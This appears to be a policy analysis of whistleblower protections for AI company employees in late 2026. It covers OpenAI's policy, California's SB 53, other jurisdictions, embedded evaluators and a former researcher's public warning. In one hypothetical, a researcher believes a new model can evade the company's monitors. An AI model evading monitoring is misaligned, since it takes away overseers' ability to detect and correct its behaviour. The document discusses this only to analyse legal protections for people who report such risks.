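The promises OpenAI made in 2024 are still the main protection for its critics. The main text of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) mentions neither non-disparagement clauses nor equity. The policy forbids retaliation against employees, interns, contractors and others working for the company, but it protects former employees only in the EU. Someone who left OpenAI, criticised it and was then excluded from a share sale would have to rely on what the company told the press and the Senate in 2024.

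California law does not allow exit agreements to stop people from discussing conduct at work that they reasonably believe is illegal. A company could still ask a departing researcher to keep quiet about a reckless but legal decision, as long as she remained free to go to the authorities.

### Anonymous reports

OpenAI's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, lets the company ask follow-up questions without learning who sent a report. OpenAI says it cannot use the system's metadata to identify anyone. The letter asked for a "verifiably" anonymous process, but OpenAI has not published an outside test of its claim about the metadata.

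The letter also called for reports to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. At OpenAI, reports go to the compliance team, which consults experts and may pass a safety concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation. If an employee reported that executives knew a model was dangerous and released it anyway, the team could conclude that the executives were the right people to decide and were well informed, and close the case. AIWI found no right of appeal in the policy and no direct route to the committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

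In other ways the policy goes further than the law. Employees may report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, a scope about as broad as the letter's "risk-related concerns". OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

AIWI warns that promises in a company policy may not be enforceable, because most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at any time. It advises employees to see a lawyer before making a serious report, and cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell a manager first, so that figure does not prove that internal reports are riskier. In *The White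 House wants AI companies to police themselves*, AIWI's head, Koch (2026), used OpenAI's autumn dismissals to argue that self-policing is dangerous.

### Going to the public

OpenAI tells its staff they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", meaning government bodies, including Congress, and need not warn the company first. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct, and makes no exception for serious dangers or for concerns the company has ignored.

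OpenAI's appendix for the EU lists the limited cases in which the Whistleblower Directive may protect a public disclosure. OpenAI therefore recognises something like the letter's fourth principle where the law requires it. As a result, an engineer in Dublin might keep her job after a disclosure that would get a colleague in San Francisco fired.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code, starting at section 1107. The chapter bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for protected reports, or from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports.

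A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). This would include most researchers who test models for dangerous abilities. It might not include a data-centre engineer who notices that anyone can copy the weights, or a salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing a model. Earlier drafts of the law also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing the group.

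The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's own transparency rules, for example by making a materially false statement about whether it follows its safety framework.

Under SB 53, an employee who reports a danger need not prove that a law has been broken, which partly fills the gap that the letter's signers complained about. But many serious concerns fall well short of the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a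 product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason, worries about children using a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's threshold.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to the press, the public, outside researchers or independent evaluators. It also leaves out reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, although it makes that office responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents. An employee who contacts the office would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute for protection.

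Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and share summaries every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. These rules come close to meeting the part of the letter's second principle about the board, but they do not require the channel to reach a regulator or an independent organisation.

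An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use SB 53's reporting channel, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. The law's ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is harder to show. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear may therefore use the channel and still lack protection under SB 53 if the company identifies her.

AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy does not promise the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The law requires all of this, and OpenAI may do it in practice, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know what she is entitled to. This is why Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the duty to post workers' rights in the workplace, despite her wider criticism of the law.

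SB 53 also helps employees it does not cover, because section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a violation of a state statute to a government agency. A salesperson with good evidence that her company lied about following its safety framework could therefore report the lie to the attorney general and be protected. Before 2026, she might not have been able to name a law that the lie broke.

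### New York, Illinois, the EU and Congress

| Place | What an employee may report | Protected recipients | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Under the general whistleblower law, violations of law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | General law in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Under the general whistleblower law, violations of law and substantial and specific dangers to employees or to public health or safety | Supervisors, directors and public bodies | General law in force. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 |
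| EU | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, as a last resort, the public | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |
| United States (AI Whistleblower Protection Act) | AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal agencies and Congress | Not enacted |

New York's RAISE Act copied much of SB 53 but not its whistleblower rules. Employees in New York rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects them better in some ways. It covers every kind of worker, including former employees and many contractors, and doesn't require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. However, an employee must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless she has a good reason not to, such as an imminent danger or a likely cover-up.

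Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may find problems that employees are afraid to report, but an audit does not stop a company from firing someone. The state's general whistleblower law, unusually, protects some disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer. A lawyer could argue that this covers disclosures to a senior member of an evaluator's team, though the legislature was probably not thinking of evaluators when it wrote the rule.

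In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and keep the models adequately secure, so employees who report weak security or a skipped risk assessment may well be reporting a breach. They can report anonymously through the EU AI Office's online channel. They can also go public under the conditions in Article 15 of the directive, which is the closest provision in force to the letter's fourth principle.

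The federal bill would help a person like Leopold Aschenbrenner more directly than any of the state laws. It would protect reports of security lapses that might let someone, including a foreign government, steal advanced AI technology, which was the subject of his memo to OpenAI's board. But Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to expand the proposals, and it is not publicly known to have become law since. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, someone will have to reintroduce it.

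### A researcher who talks to an evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer in California tests whether the company's monitors catch misbehaving models. She comes to believe that the newest model can evade them. An independent evaluator is on site to study a different model, so she describes the problem to one of the evaluator's staff on a private messaging app. The company finds out and fires her for using an unapproved channel.

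Under SB 53 she is very likely a covered employee, and a model that evades its monitors might well pose a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 does not protect her message, because the evaluator who received it is not a government authority, has no authority over her and is not another employee of the company. The seriousness of the danger and the evaluator's expertise do not change this.

Section 1102.5 has the same difficulty, and it also requires her to reasonably believe that the information reveals a violation of law. She could meet that condition if the company had publicly promised to monitor its models and was misrepresenting what it did. The statute protects testimony to public bodies and disclosures to government agencies, people with authority over her and colleagues who can investigate, but not a conversation with a nonprofit.

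She might still win, depending on several facts:

- Whether she also told someone on the list. If she had taken the same concern to her manager or the attorney general, she could argue that the company fired her for that report. Once she showed that it contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.
- How the company treated others. Its best defence would be that it always fires people who discuss work with outsiders on private apps. Colleagues who had done so and kept their jobs would badly damage that defence.
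- What the company expected her to do next. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it thinks she may report a violation to an agency. An executive's email predicting that she would call the attorney general could give her a claim even if she never did.
- What she wrote. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A message saying that the monitors miss a certain kind of behaviour is much safer than one explaining the model's design.
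- Who had engaged the evaluator. If it was working for a government agency and she knew this, she could argue that she was reporting to the agency through it.
- What the rule on channels said, and when she learned of it.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation they had worked on. But since January, OpenAI had listed the "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" as a security violation, which makes it harder to argue that private messages about work were clearly acceptable. It is still unclear whether the messages broke this rule, because a manager may have authorised them.

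The researcher in the example could have protected herself legally by reporting to the attorney general first, or at the same time. But that might have been less useful, since the evaluator would probably have understood the technical problem much faster.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices and examine confidential material. Both had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

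Anthropic started by giving six people from METR company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably, even between evaluators at the same company.

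| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, explicitly not employee-like |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
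| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what employees told it | Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| May the evaluator say how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Boero (2026) presented the right to publish without a veto as the main news in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Redaction can still remove a great deal. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers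 can at least see how much they have to take on trust.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-like access Sam Altman promised. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

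Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities. It may not publish results about internal-only models. This restriction could matter most, because a company's staff often become worried about a model months before its release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so the board should learn of a problem with an internal model even if the public does not.

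None of these organisations has announced a channel for employees' concerns. They study particular models and systems, so a concern about something else may fall outside their agreed scope. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy does not name them among the outside authorities to which staff may report. An employee whom OpenAI has told to help an evaluator is presumably safe when she answers its questions, but it is much less clear whether she is safe if she volunteers a complaint.

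Apollo's rule about employee discussions is sensible because a single employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But the rule also makes it harder for employees to stay anonymous. If Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to something only four people knew, OpenAI can guess who talked. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined, which would warn readers that something was missing but not tell them what.

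An employee can avoid much of this by giving the evaluator a lead instead of testimony. If she suggests that Apollo look at a certain week of monitoring records, it could find the problem itself without relying on her word. This works only if the evaluator already has access to those records, and she would be wise not to send the suggestion to a company laptop. In a serious case, Transluce can also take its own concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, a route that OpenAI's policy does not offer its staff.

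Embedded evaluators could become the independent organisation that the letter asked for if companies gave them the right to receive any safety concern and a way to hide its source, and promised not to punish people who report to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating problems. A six-week pilot is too short to meet these recommendations, or for many employees to get to know an evaluator well enough to trust it.

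### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months to warn the public about AI. He wrote on X that the people building it earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days.

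Coxon appears to have done this without revealing a secret. What researchers privately believe might count as confidential under a very broad agreement, but two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly said much the same under their own names. The company also warned of possible "existential risks to humanity" when it filed to go public, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

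The two employees' posts are some evidence that Anthropic tolerates open discussion of danger, which is part of the letter's third principle. But this was a fairly easy test, because they expressed a fear that their employer shares. Coxon went further and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It would be a much better test if a current employee repeated that accusation or said that a particular Anthropic model was unsafe to release.

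Coxon gave up his equity when he left. After only four months he had probably not earned any of it, so the letter's first principle would not have helped him. His loss may still have been a lot of money, but it is therefore not comparable to OpenAI's threat to Daniel Kokotajlo.

Coxon's warning drew far more attention in Congress than most technical disclosures could, but it gave legislators little to check. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon could say how worried he was, but his confidentiality obligations would probably have kept him from backing up the warning with test results or internal forecasts, if he had any.

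A legislative hearing offers a partial way around this. Coxon agreed to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were also due to appear. The Straits Times reports that Menin's office had warned three of the companies that it could subpoena them, and that the council did subpoena SpaceX's AI unit. Former employees can tell a body with subpoena power what kind of records to request from the company. They still have to be careful, because the existence of a particular test may be secret.

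Federal whistleblower immunity would not protect a witness who revealed trade secrets at a public hearing. It covers disclosures to local officials, but only confidential reports of suspected violations of law. A witness with sensitive evidence of a crime would do better to give it to the council's lawyers in private. The immunity does not cover evidence showing only that a legal project is dangerous, whether the witness gives it in public or in private.

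The council was also considering a bill, sponsored by Menin, to give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of any fines the city recovers. That might persuade some employees to risk their careers, but it would have paid Coxon nothing for his warning, because the work he described is legal.
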